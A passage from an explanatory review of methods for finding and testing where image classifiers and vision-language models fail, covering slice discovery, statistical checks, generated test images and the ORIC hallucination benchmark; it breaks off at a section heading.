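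The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the pictures, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures CLIP ranked highest, but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. It is therefore safer to conclude that Domino helped than that its users are right 73% of the time.

Even when shown random errors, participants formed a correct hypothesis roughly a third of the time. The study did not ask any participants to guess from ordinary pictures alone, so it is unclear how much of this success came from studying the errors and how much from a general sense of what makes an object hard to see.

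### Descriptions that fit the slice but not the failure

People found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their hypotheses about those slices matched more of the pictures. But hypotheses that matched more pictures were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

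Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for groups with many errors, and so may return the failures from a larger group that the model mostly handles well. The invented numbers below show how this could happen with a cow detector.

| Pictures | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cows on beaches | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Large cows on beaches | 180 | 9 | 5% |
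| All cows on beaches | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Small cows on grass | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Large cows on grass | 1,620 | 81 | 5% |
| All cows on grass | 1,800 | 189 | 10.5% |

Suppose the algorithm returns the 20 small cows on beaches as a slice, and the detector misses 12 of them. It misses them because they are small, but a person could easily overlook their size and blame the beach, which appears in every picture. Overall, the detector misses cows on beaches no more often than cows on grass.

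Now suppose that people usually photograph beach cows from far away, so that 160 of the 200 are small. The detector then misses 98 of the 200, or 49%, and "cows on beaches" passes the 20-point test. The beach has no effect, because the detector misses large cows on beaches as rarely as large cows on grass. The hypothesis is correct about where the detector fails, which may be enough to decide where to use it, but it is wrong about why, because the higher miss rate comes from the cows' size rather than the beach.

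### Different readings of the same slice

All three participants wrote equivalent hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Two of the three agreed on 18 slices, and all three wrote different hypotheses for the other 12.

Two annotators decided which hypotheses were equivalent, and a pair counted as equivalent if either of them thought so. Requiring both to agree would have produced even more disagreement between hypotheses, because both accepted only 26 of the 48 pairs that at least one annotator called equivalent.

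Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, people often joined two groups with "or", as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one group per description, so two people who noticed the same two patterns could describe different ones. A team could test each description as a separate hypothesis.

### From a slice to a tested hypothesis

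A sound test of "the detector misses cows because they are on beaches" could go as follows.

1. Write the hypothesis down before looking at more pictures, with a rule for what counts as a match and the smallest gap that would matter. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.
2. Gather fresh pictures that match, without looking at the model's answers. Leave out the slice that suggested the hypothesis.
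3. Gather controls that differ only in the suspected feature. Here these would be cows of the same size and in similar poses, but on grass. Real photographs rarely come in such pairs, which is one reason to generate images.
4. Run the model on both sets and compare the error rates, with an interval around the difference.

If the model gets a share p₁ of n₁ matching pictures wrong and a share p₂ of n₂ controls, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

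(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose the detector misses 60 of 200 cows on beaches and 40 of 200 matched cows on grass. The difference is 10 percentage points and the interval runs from 1.6 to 18.4. The beach probably matters, but its effect could be negligible or large. (Edited copies of the same photograph call for a paired test instead.)

The formula also shows that the verdicts on single hypotheses in the student experiment are rough. If the network is wrong on 40% of 40 matching pictures and 20% of 100 comparison pictures, the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 37 points. With only 15 matching pictures, it runs from about −6 to 46. Some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold were therefore probably misjudged. The matching pictures also came from the collection that the algorithms had searched, so the participant may have already seen some of them.

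Several participants wanted to check their guesses against more pictures as they wrote them. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an interface for this, in which users test a hypothesis about a slice and then save or delete the slice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools also look for pictures that contradict the hypothesis, since most tools retrieve pictures similar to those that suggested it.

### Why the test needs fresh data

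If a tool proposes 200 slices and the model does no worse on any of them than elsewhere, testing each slice at the 5% level will flag about 200 × 0.05 = 10 by mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A developer would then have about ten apparent weaknesses, each illustrated with a set of pictures. Retesting those ten at the same level on new pictures would leave 0.5 false discoveries on average.

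Ten is optimistic, because it holds only if nobody looked at the errors before choosing the slices. Slice discovery selects slices for their errors, so testing those slices on the same pictures would flag many more than ten.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% for each of 200 slices. That makes false discoveries rare but hides many real weaknesses. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing instead. The tool starts with a budget of error probability, spends part of it on each test and earns some back whenever a test finds something. This limits the ratio

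E(V) / E(R) ≤ α

where E(V) is the expected number of false discoveries and E(R) the expected number of all discoveries. The number of tests need not be known in advance, so the method suits a person who keeps thinking of new slices. It does not make it safe to test a hypothesis on the pictures that suggested it.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested Domino's automatic captions on new photographs. They ran two versions of Domino on six ImageNet classes, then searched for pictures matching the captions in LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images paired with text. ViT-H/14, a strong classifier, failed on 8.6% of the matching pictures for one version and 7.3% for the other. It failed on 1.3% of pictures retrieved with plain phrases such as "a photo of a broom", and on 11.5% of the original ImageNet pictures, where the definition of failure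 was looser. The captions led to somewhat harder pictures than the plain phrases did, but not to groups on which the model did badly. The caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of the pictures that matched it.

These averages leave out captions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which were 62% of the captions from one version and 33% from the other. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so an error rate of 11.5% leaves Domino only about six errors per class from which to form five groups. The students had a weaker network and a larger collection, and they wrote the descriptions themselves.

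### Do people find failures faster with these tools?

Madras and Zemel hoped that automation would help people form and explore hypotheses faster. The student experiment cannot show whether it does, because participants took 30 to 55 minutes for their 12 groups and the published times are not broken down by algorithm. Checking the hypotheses also took work, since each of the 180 required looking at up to 80 pictures, or up to 14,400 in total.

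Two tools in which people and models search together provide better evidence on speed. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which tests language systems. The user starts with a few test sentences, and the language model GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these through the system under test and lists the likely failures first. The user keeps the valid ones, and GPT-3 writes more based on those.

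Gao and colleagues built AdaVision to test image models. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", CLIP retrieves photographs, and the user marks the model's answers as right or wrong. The next search combines the topic's embedding with the embeddings of pictures the model got wrong, so it moves towards similar failures. GPT-3 also proposes topics. In some cases it is prompted for unexpected places to see the object, which amounts to a search for out-of-context examples.

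| Tool and participants | Comparison | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest, 10 experts | CheckList, in which people write tests with templates | valid failing tests per minute | about 5 times as many |
| AdaTest, 24 non-experts | typing sentences and seeing predictions at once | failing tests per minute | about 10 times as many |
| AdaVision, 40 people with graduate-level training | the same search tool without adaptation or suggestions | people who found a topic with at least 8 or 10 failures | 28, compared with 16 |

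CheckList is a reasonable baseline for the experts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced it, 18 people tested a system for spotting duplicate questions, and users new to the task found significant bugs within two hours. The AdaTest experts had eight minutes for each of eight tasks, and AdaTest did worse than CheckList in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task. The non-experts always worked by hand first, so they may have learned something before they switched to AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning could account for at most a 2.5-fold speedup, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

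Each participant spent one round of 15 or 20 minutes with the full AdaVision tool and one with the reduced version, for a total of 12 hours per version. With the full tool, 12 people found two or more failure-prone topics and another 16 found one, for a total of at least 40, or 3.3 per hour. With the reduced version, they found at least 17, or 1.4 per hour. The reduced version still used CLIP and ran the model automatically, so the comparison does not show how much faster AdaVision is than an entirely manual search.

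These counts measure how many failures people found, not whether they drew correct hypotheses from them. One AdaTest participant found that a commercial system read "I really like this place" as neutral, although it read "I really liked this place" as positive. The system may have a weakness with the present tense, or it may fail only on that sentence. A tester who collects 20 failing variants may have found only one weakness. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates before counting the experts' failures, but the remaining failures could still share a weakness. Some failures were also invalid. The non-experts looked for harmless political comments that a filter classed as toxic, and other raters judged their tests acceptable only half as often when the non-experts wrote on behalf of the opposing political side.

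AdaVision comes closer to tested hypotheses because each discovery is a named group. Ten failures do not establish a failure rate, since the search steers towards failures. But Gao and colleagues took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and retrieved pictures that the testers had not seen. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of these pictures, more than three times the rate for Domino's captions. Several of the discoveries concern context. For example, the classifier tended to label kitchen countertops "microwave" and witch hats "cauldron", even when no microwave or cauldron was there.

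Further training on 20 pictures per topic raised accuracy on other pictures of the same topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the objects raised it to 82.5%, so the topics must capture something that the failures share. The comparison doesn't show that the countertop itself causes the error, because it has no controls matched for size or viewpoint.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

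Recent user studies provide little evidence about speed, and most don't measure whether people's hypotheses were correct. Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* (2025) with its predecessor, and all preferred *HiBug2* on all four criteria. The questionnaire for *CLEAR* (2025), a tool for analysing language model errors, covers trust and confidence. The study of *Divisi* (2025), a tool for finding subgroups in data, used an open-ended session with interview questions.

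*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 24 people looked for problems in image generators. They explored more prompts, images and criteria with visual aids and suggestions from a language model than without guidance. Wider exploration may lead to better hypotheses, but these counts do not show that it did.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing productivity. Each of 71 people tried to make a conversational shopping assistant fail, once with AI help and once without. The help raised the average success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. It introduced people to new strategies but could also narrow what they tried next, and they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. If a tool both proposes failures and judges them, some of the speed may come from people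 not checking its judgments.

Knowing a real pattern of failure does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught users where a language model tends to err. The users became better at anticipating its errors, but person and model together showed no similar gain in accuracy.

The evidence for Madras and Zemel's suggestion is therefore limited. AdaTest and AdaVision help people find failures faster, but none of these studies tests whether people with automation produce more hypotheses per hour that hold up in a controlled test than people without it.

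Coming up with hypotheses may also be the easier part of the work now. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) predicts that a frontier language model, given a description of an unexpected behaviour, will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to produce a roughly correct explanation. This assumes that somebody has already noticed the behaviour. If one guess in 100 is right and a developer tests them all at the 5% level, about five wrong guesses will also pass. The time saved therefore depends on how easily the developer can get fresh examples and matched controls.

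## Generating images of objects in unusual settings

Some of the students' hypotheses went untested because COCO contained too few matching pictures. Larger collections help, but they can also lack rare combinations, and a search returns the closest matches even if nothing fits. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) searched Bing and LAION-5B, the collection that AdaVision searches, for plates in various settings. Many of the results lacked either the plate or the setting.

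A text-to-image model can generate pictures of objects in settings where they are rarely photographed. Most such models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that matches the text remains. A researcher can request a thousand pictures of a cow on a beach and a thousand of a cow on grass, to get both the rare examples and the controls. But a generated picture may not show what the researcher asked for, and it may differ from a photograph in ways that affect the classifier. A drop in accuracy on generated pictures is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier relies on context than the same drop on photographs.

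### From errors to captions and back to pictures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined two existing models. Imagen turns text into pictures, and Flamingo describes pictures in words. For a classifier f and a class y, they looked for a caption z that makes errors more likely:

P( f(x) ≠ y | class y, caption z ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | class y )

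Their pipeline has five steps.

1. Generate pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure the error rate. An error counts only if the classifier's top three answers include neither the right class nor a close relative of it.
2. Sort the misclassified pictures by the wrong answer, and group those that look alike to a pretrained network.
3. Let Flamingo describe the pictures in short sentences, and combine the sentences that best fit the whole group. One caption put the fly on a yellow flower, in focus, against a blurred green background.
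4. Generate new pictures from the caption and compare their error rate with the rate from step 1.
5. Shorten the caption by testing each sentence separately and then dropping adjectives. The yellow flower became "a flower".

Domino also describes groups of errors, but it leaves users to test the descriptions. Here, step 4 tests the description on pictures that were not used to write it.

Wiles and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They picked three classes at random and, for each one, chose a wrong label by hand to investigate. They then generated images until the classifier had produced that label 20 times.

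| Class | Words added to the prompt | Any serious error | Wrong answer investigated | Rate of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | none | 0.11% | snow leopard | 0.00022% |
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.0032% |
| fly | none | 0.48% | bee | 0.0014% |
| fly | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | bee | 0.72% |
| crayfish | none | 0.93% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% |
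| crayfish | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | chainlink fence | 1.73% |

The flower makes the answer "bee" about 500 times as likely. With only 20 cases on each side, the true ratio could be roughly half or twice that, but the effect is clearly large. The error is still rare, since the classifier calls about one in 140 flies on flowers a bee. A developer may care about the ratio when studying what the classifier has learned, but needs the absolute rate to decide whether to use it.

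The flower is context in the sense used here, because it helps to predict "bee". The net is a less clear case because it covers part of the crayfish and looks much like a chainlink fence. The classifier may have recognised the wrong object instead of inferring a fence from the surroundings. Wiles and colleagues describe this as a failure to determine which object is the subject of the picture.

A wider search found 36 more confusions, again with mixed causes. Placing a jeep in the snow raised the rate of "snowplow" answers from 0.30% to 17.86%, a clear case of misleading context. But a red dot on a white envelope led to the answer "ping-pong ball", which has to do with the envelope's own appearance.

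### Whether the failures occur outside Imagen

The pipeline's final check looks for the same failures in images from other sources. When DALL·E 2, another generator, drew 30 flies from the plain prompt, the classifier labeled 18 correctly and none as bees. With the flower added to the prompt, it labeled 14 correctly and nine as bees. Adding the net to the crayfish prompt raised the number of "chainlink fence" labels from none to four out of 30. With a third generator, Stable Diffusion, the net raised the number of errors from four to 16, but the flower raised it only from one to two.

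Wiles and colleagues also downloaded 30 real photographs for each description through Google Image Search. With the flower, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two, and with the net, the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from zero to four. Differences this small could be due to chance.

A larger check tested the 36 additional confusions on five separately trained ResNet-50s, with up to 100 photographs per description. Six occurred in real photographs, and the added words made all six more frequent. The table shows four of these.

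| Confusion | Added description | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin as hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| chameleon as agama | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| lighthouse as submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| lighter as candle | with a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

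The other 30 confusions never occurred in the real photographs, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to the small number of photographs. That is plausible for a confusion with a rate of 1%, which has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 pictures. It does not explain the absence of confusions that were common in the generated pictures, such as the white, fluffy feather boa classified as a Maltese dog (41.67%) and the confusion involving the envelope with the red dot (75%). Either the photographs did not match the descriptions, or these failures depend on how Imagen generates feather boas and envelopes. The pipeline is therefore good at suggesting failures, but each one must be checked on real photographs.

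### What the generator leaves out or gets wrong

The pipeline takes its captions from images that Imagen generated from a plain prompt, so it is unlikely to suggest snow if Imagen rarely generates cats in snow. Wiles and colleagues tested this by asking for Persian cats walking in snow. Compared with the green background that the pipeline had found, snow raised the overall error rate from 0.64% to 8.15% and made the wrong label "snow leopard" five times as likely. The pipeline had missed this more harmful setting, which a person could have guessed from the label.

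Imagen also gets frequencies wrong. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 generated crayfish pictures contained a blue one. An error rate measured on generated pictures therefore applies to Imagen's mix of scenes, which may be very different from the mix a classifier is used on.

The prompt also serves as the oracle, so any picture generated from a request for a fly is labelled a fly. In a check of 2,000 pictures from 200 classes, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family. The second figure is higher than the serious error rates for plain prompts in the first table. The average may not apply to cats, flies and crayfish, but at such rates a filter that selects misclassified pictures can collect many that the generator got wrong. Mislabelled photographs in ImageNet-A cause the same problem, although those errors came from careless annotators.

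Still, different networks share many of the failures. Wiles and colleagues used captions of ImageNet-A pictures to generate two large sets of errors. Of the 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, a second one trained the same way failed on 78%. Networks of other designs that had trained on more data failed on 39% to 53%. When another network trained on part of the second set, its accuracy on the rest of that set rose from 5.60% to 88.11%, while its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen almost no such gain from training on ImageNet-A. The generated errors may have more patterns in common, including some that come from Imagen, so the gain might not carry over to photographs.

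An obvious remedy for the missing snow is to start from a list of unusual settings. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each class, such as deserts and caves for sea lions. CLIP then matched each of a classifier's errors to one of these backgrounds, and Stable Diffusion generated images of those scenes as extra training data. They report accuracy gains of about 21% on difficult groups across 40 models. However, the matching is a weak way to explain errors, because CLIP has to choose from the list of uncommon backgrounds and so assigns one even to a sea lion on an ordinary beach.

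### Choosing the next combination to generate

Generating pictures takes a lot of computing time. Wiles and colleagues had to generate 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier misclassified as snow leopards. Combining settings multiplies the time needed. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani et al., 2024) tested a dog classifier with seven locations, four kinds of weather, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints. That gives 1,344 combinations, or 1,032 without impossible ones such as a sunny night.

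As a reference, they first tested all 1,032 combinations. For each one, they generated 50 valid pictures with Stable Diffusion, using CLIP to discard any picture that matched another combination's description better than its own. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination. They could then replay different search strategies on the stored results.

Bayesian optimisation is a general method for finding the best or worst case of something that is expensive to measure. It fits a cheap model to the results so far, uses that model to choose the next measurement, and then refits it. Here the cheap model is a linear one called Lasso, which predicts the classifier's accuracy by adding up a weight for each attribute:

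predicted accuracy = b + w(location) + w(weather) + w(time) + w(colour) + w(viewpoint)

Lasso chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (measured − predicted)² + λ · Σ |w|

The second term pushes weights with little evidence behind them to zero, which helps while there are few results.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that after ten random tests b is 0.95, and that the weights are −0.12 for blue, −0.08 for a rear view, −0.06 for night and 0 for everything else. The predicted accuracy is 0.75 for a rear view of a blue dog by day and 0.89 for a front view of a white dog at night, so the search tests the blue dog first. If the measured accuracy is 0.90, the penalties for "blue" and "rear view" shrink, and the search moves on to other settings.

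Le Coz and colleagues counted how many combinations each strategy had to test to find the 103 with the lowest accuracy, about 10% of the total. Bayesian optimisation found them all after testing about 40% of the combinations according to the text, or about 300 (29%) according to a graph caption. At 12 minutes per test, that is 60 to 83 hours of computing, compared with about 200 for all 1,032 combinations. Random search would have found only about 30 of the 103 after 300 tests, and would need 1,023 tests on average to find them all.

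A genetic algorithm, which recombines the combinations that the classifier has handled worst so far, did better than random search but not as well as Bayesian optimisation. Combinatorial testing, a software-testing method that covers every pair or triple of values with few tests, was hardly better than random search. The classifier did well on most of the 61 combinations used to cover every triple. The method spreads tests evenly, but the failures were concentrated in combinations with certain attributes.

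The saving depends on that concentration. The linear model has a weight for "white" and one for "snow" but none for the two together, so it could miss a dog that is hard to see only because it is white on white. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete search may miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons than the others. Users also can't tell when the search has found the worst 10% unless they have tested every combination.

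Some low scores reflect how Stable Diffusion drew the image rather than the attributes in the prompt. It added sunglasses to dogs at the beach and sometimes ignored the requested viewpoint. It drew almost every green dog in the mountains on a rainy night as a cartoon, but not when snow replaced the rain. Green and blue dogs are also not out of context in the sense used here, because a real photograph would show one only if somebody had dyed the dog. The method saves computing time, but it does not suggest new kinds of context because a person had to write the list of attributes.

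### COinCO: replacing one object in a photograph

Inpainting changes only a marked region of a photograph, whereas a generator that draws the whole scene can change many things at once. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses inpainting to build COinCO from COCO, whose annotations include an outline of each object.

For each photograph, they picked one object at random, drew a box slightly larger than the object, and chose one of COCO's 80 object categories at random. Stable Diffusion then filled the box with an object from that category. Because it often failed with small objects, they enlarged the area around the box first and shrank the result afterwards. They used an object detector, YOLOv8x, to check whether the new object was in the box. If not, they tried again, and they discarded the photograph after three failed attempts. This left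 97,722 pictures.

Three vision-language models (Molmo, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5) labelled each new object as in or out of context. The criteria were whether its position and size were reasonable and whether it could occur together with the other objects in the scene. An object that violated any one of these was out of context. All three models gave the same label to 73,929 pictures, "out of context" for 64,879 and "in context" for 9,050. In Madras and Zemel's terms, the auxiliary information C consists of the three labels, and φ = 1 if all three are "out of context".

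People checked 1,000 of these labels and agreed with 95.10%, but that figure applies only to pictures on which the models agreed. Yang and colleagues gave the other 23,793 no context label, so the labelled set leaves out many borderline cases. It also includes objects that hardly count as rare but possible, such as a tiny zebra next to a person on a beach. Unlike a cow on a road, a zebra that small does not exist.

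COinCO has almost 65,000 examples, far more than the 209 photographs that Choi, Torralba and Willsky collected by hand. But having out-of-context pictures does not show that any model fails on them. Yang and colleagues used theirs to train models that judge whether an object fits its context, to predict which object belongs in a gap, and to help locate faked regions. None of these tasks compares how well a model recognises the same kind of object in and out of context. The pictures might also be useful as hard negatives. For example, a street scene whose only car has been removed still suggests a car.

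The detector also misses many successful insertions. In a test on 1,000 hand-checked pictures, 93.78% of the objects that YOLOv8x reported were really there, but it found only 67.86% of the successful insertions. The pipeline therefore treats about a third of the successful insertions as failures and redraws or discards them. If detectors rely on context, the missed objects are probably the ones that are hardest to recognise in their new surroundings. Comparing the detector's recall on objects that fit the scene with its recall on objects that don't could test this inference.

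If the inference is right, COinCO understates how much unusual settings harm recognition. It would have the opposite bias to ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a reference model gets wrong. YOLOv8x would score very well on COinCO, because this detector found the new object in every picture in the dataset.

### How much of a drop comes from the generation

Generated pictures that fool people can still differ from photographs in ways that a network detects easily. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most networks trained to tell the two apart were right more than 98% of the time. On two sets of pictures from the same generator, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Inpainting also leaves traces. CAT-Net, a program for finding faked regions, reached a pixel-level AUC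 of 97.4% on COinCO.

So moving from photographs to generated pictures is itself a shift, which may raise or lower a particular classifier's error rate by a little or a lot. On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested made serious errors on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On pictures that Imagen generated from plain prompts, it made serious errors less than 1% of the time for each class. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces typical, easy views. For these classes, comparing real photographs with generated pictures in unusual settings could therefore hide a context that increases the classifier's errors.

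The remedy is to generate pictures of the usual setting as well. In this invented example, the generator makes things harder:

| Pictures | Usual setting | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 90% | not measured |
| Generated pictures | 82% | 60% |

Someone who compares real photographs in the usual setting with generated pictures in the unusual one sees accuracy fall by 30 percentage points. The generated pictures in the usual setting split that drop into two parts:

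90 − 60 = (90 − 82) + (82 − 60) = 8 + 22

If the two effects add, generation lowers accuracy by 8 points and the setting lowers it by 22. The classifier would then correctly classify 90 − 22 = 68% of real photographs in the unusual setting.

The effects may well not add together, because generators also depend on context. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that diffusion models often fail when a prompt combines things that rarely occur together in their training data. Newer generators are not necessarily better at this. Yang and colleagues found that Flux and Qwen Image, two stronger inpainting models, were geared more toward realistic images of objects that fit the scene and were worse at inserting objects that don't.

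If the generated cow on the beach is drawn less well than the cow on grass, part of the 22-point drop comes from the drawing. Suppose the classifier gets 75% of real photographs in the unusual setting right. Then the setting lowers accuracy by only 15 points, while generation lowers it by 8 points in the usual setting and 15 in the unusual one. Detecting this requires real photographs of the unusual setting, which are hard to find. With 100 of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8.5 points, too wide to distinguish 75% from 68%. With 400, it is about 4.2 points.

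### Plates in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues describe a case in which the missing control would have mattered. They prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier got 2% of the results right. This low accuracy can't be attributed to the grass alone, because the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while those from Stable Diffusion were almost always empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass.

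To get plates like those in ImageNet, they used Textual Inversion. This method leaves the generator unchanged and learns the embedding of a new word from example pictures, so that a prompt with this word produces similar objects. They learned one word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, combined each word with descriptions such as "in the grass", and used CLIP to remove pictures that lacked the object or the setting.

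With these pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass, and 6% for empty plates. The grass does some harm, but most of the apparent failure in the first experiment came from the missing food. This is still a real weakness, since food is context too, but it was wrongly attributed to the grass. Plain prompts without the grass would have revealed the mistake, because the classifier would probably have failed on those empty plates as well.

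### Regenerating the same object

Like COinCO, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) replaces objects in COCO photographs by inpainting, but its design includes controls. The new objects are about the same real-world size as the old ones, and are sorted by how closely their names relate to the type of scene. An office, for example, might get an object that suits it well, moderately or badly. Another version of each photograph replaces the object with a new one of the same kind, such as one laptop with another.

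They then asked six vision-language models to name the object in the marked region. The table gives approximate accuracy over all the models.

| Object in the region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original | 0.8 |
| generated, same kind as the original | 0.8 |
| generated, different kind, fits the scene well | 0.5 |
| generated, different kind, fits moderately or badly | 0.4 |

The object's poor fit with the scene accounts for about 10 points of the 40-point drop between the first and last rows. Redrawing the same kind of object barely lowers the score, while using a different object that fits the scene lowers it by about 30 points. That 30-point drop may have several causes. The new objects come from a wider catalogue and may be less familiar or harder to draw, and the models may have seen the original COCO photographs in training. The scoring is also strict about names, counting "truck" as wrong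 for a car.

To test the effect of context more directly, Merlo and colleagues left the object unchanged and covered its surroundings with random noise. For objects that fitted badly with their surroundings, accuracy rose steadily as the noise got stronger. For most other objects, accuracy was highest with moderate noise and lost some of that gain at the strongest level. The noise probably helps partly by making the object stand out, but that should apply to all objects. The difference between them suggests that a mismatched scene misleads the models.

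When the noise covered the object instead, the surroundings helped. At medium noise strength, the models named about half of the original objects correctly, but almost none of the replacements of a different kind. Correct answers from the one model the team studied in detail also moved closer in meaning to the name of the scene, as one would expect if the model was filling in what usually belongs there.

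To rule out traces of inpainting as the sole explanation, they repeated the detailed analysis on VISIONS, a collection of 1,136 indoor photographs. Its creators had physically placed fitting and unfitting objects in real rooms such as kitchens and offices. The model's attention, which measures how much each part of a picture contributes to the answer, shifted towards unfitting objects there as well, so inpainting can't be the only reason the model treats them differently.

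## ORIC: testing vision-language models against a language model's expectations

Generated scenes always leave some doubt about how well the generator drew the object. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using unaltered COCO photographs and changing only the question. They ask a vision-language model whether a named object is in the picture, using both hard positives and hard negatives. ORIC picks these using what a language model and CLIP have learned about which things go together, whereas NOOCh uses fixed rules about areas and captions. A revised version with results for newer models appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

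### What ORIC adds to POPE

Most tests of this kind build on POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it to measure how often models report objects that are not in the picture. POPE asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and accepts only yes or no. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), POPE takes 500 images from each of three datasets and asks about three present and three absent objects per image.

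*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes the three ways POPE chooses absent objects. The random subset uses any absent object, the popular subset uses those frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial subset uses those that often occur with objects in the image.

Li and colleagues criticise POPE for neglecting context, which is only partly fair because its adversarial subset already consists of hard negatives chosen by co-occurrence counts. But POPE does not select the present objects by context, so it includes hard positives only by chance. The counts also depend on which objects happened to appear together in one dataset, whereas a language model can consider a whole list of objects at once and draw on knowledge from outside the dataset.

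### One photograph through both steps

The first step uses COCO's list of the objects in a photograph and the boxes around them. For each kind of object, it computes the total area that the boxes cover, and then splits the list at the median. The larger objects serve as the context and the smaller ones as candidates for a question. Here is an invented living room:

| Object | Share of the picture | Role | Language model's answer |
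|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 35% | context | |
| person | 15% | context | |
| TV | 8% | context | |
| umbrella | 3% | candidate | no |
| banana | 1% | candidate | no |
| remote control | 0.4% | candidate | yes |

The language model receives the words "couch", "person" and "TV" and the name of one candidate object, but not the photograph. ORIC prompts it to judge whether the candidate is present, based on common sense and what usually occurs together. ORIC keeps the candidates that get a "no", here the umbrella and the banana. Both are in the photograph, so the correct answer to "Is there an umbrella in the image?" is yes.

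In the second step, CLIP finds the photograph that looks most like the first, perhaps another living room. For each object absent from this second photograph, CLIP compares the photograph with a phrase such as "an image contains chair". If "chair" scores 0.25, "cat" 0.24, "clock" 0.22 and "truck" 0.15, ORIC writes questions about the two highest-scoring objects, the chair and the cat, and the correct answer to both is no. In the paper's example, the first step selects an apple, a banana and an orange, and the second selects an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

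The benchmark contains 500 such pairs of photographs, with two questions per photograph, for a total of 2,000 questions. Pairing similar photographs makes it harder for a model to answer from the general look of a scene. For a given object, the most similar "yes" and "no" images are much closer together than in POPE, with a cosine distance of 0.14 instead of 0.37 when measured with one image encoder. Two other encoders gave similar results.

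Both steps can select questions that are not very misleading. CLIP only ranks the absent objects, so it returns two even if neither fits the scene well. The first step's prompt uses the wording "can you determine whether" the candidate is present, so the language model may answer "no" because it cannot determine this, not because the object would be surprising.

Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found six errors (2%), some from wrong COCO labels and others from contexts that did not mislead. However, they counted borderline cases as correct. They rated the mismatch between object and context as strong in 169 questions and borderline in 125 (42%).

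### The pilot with 50 rewritten questions

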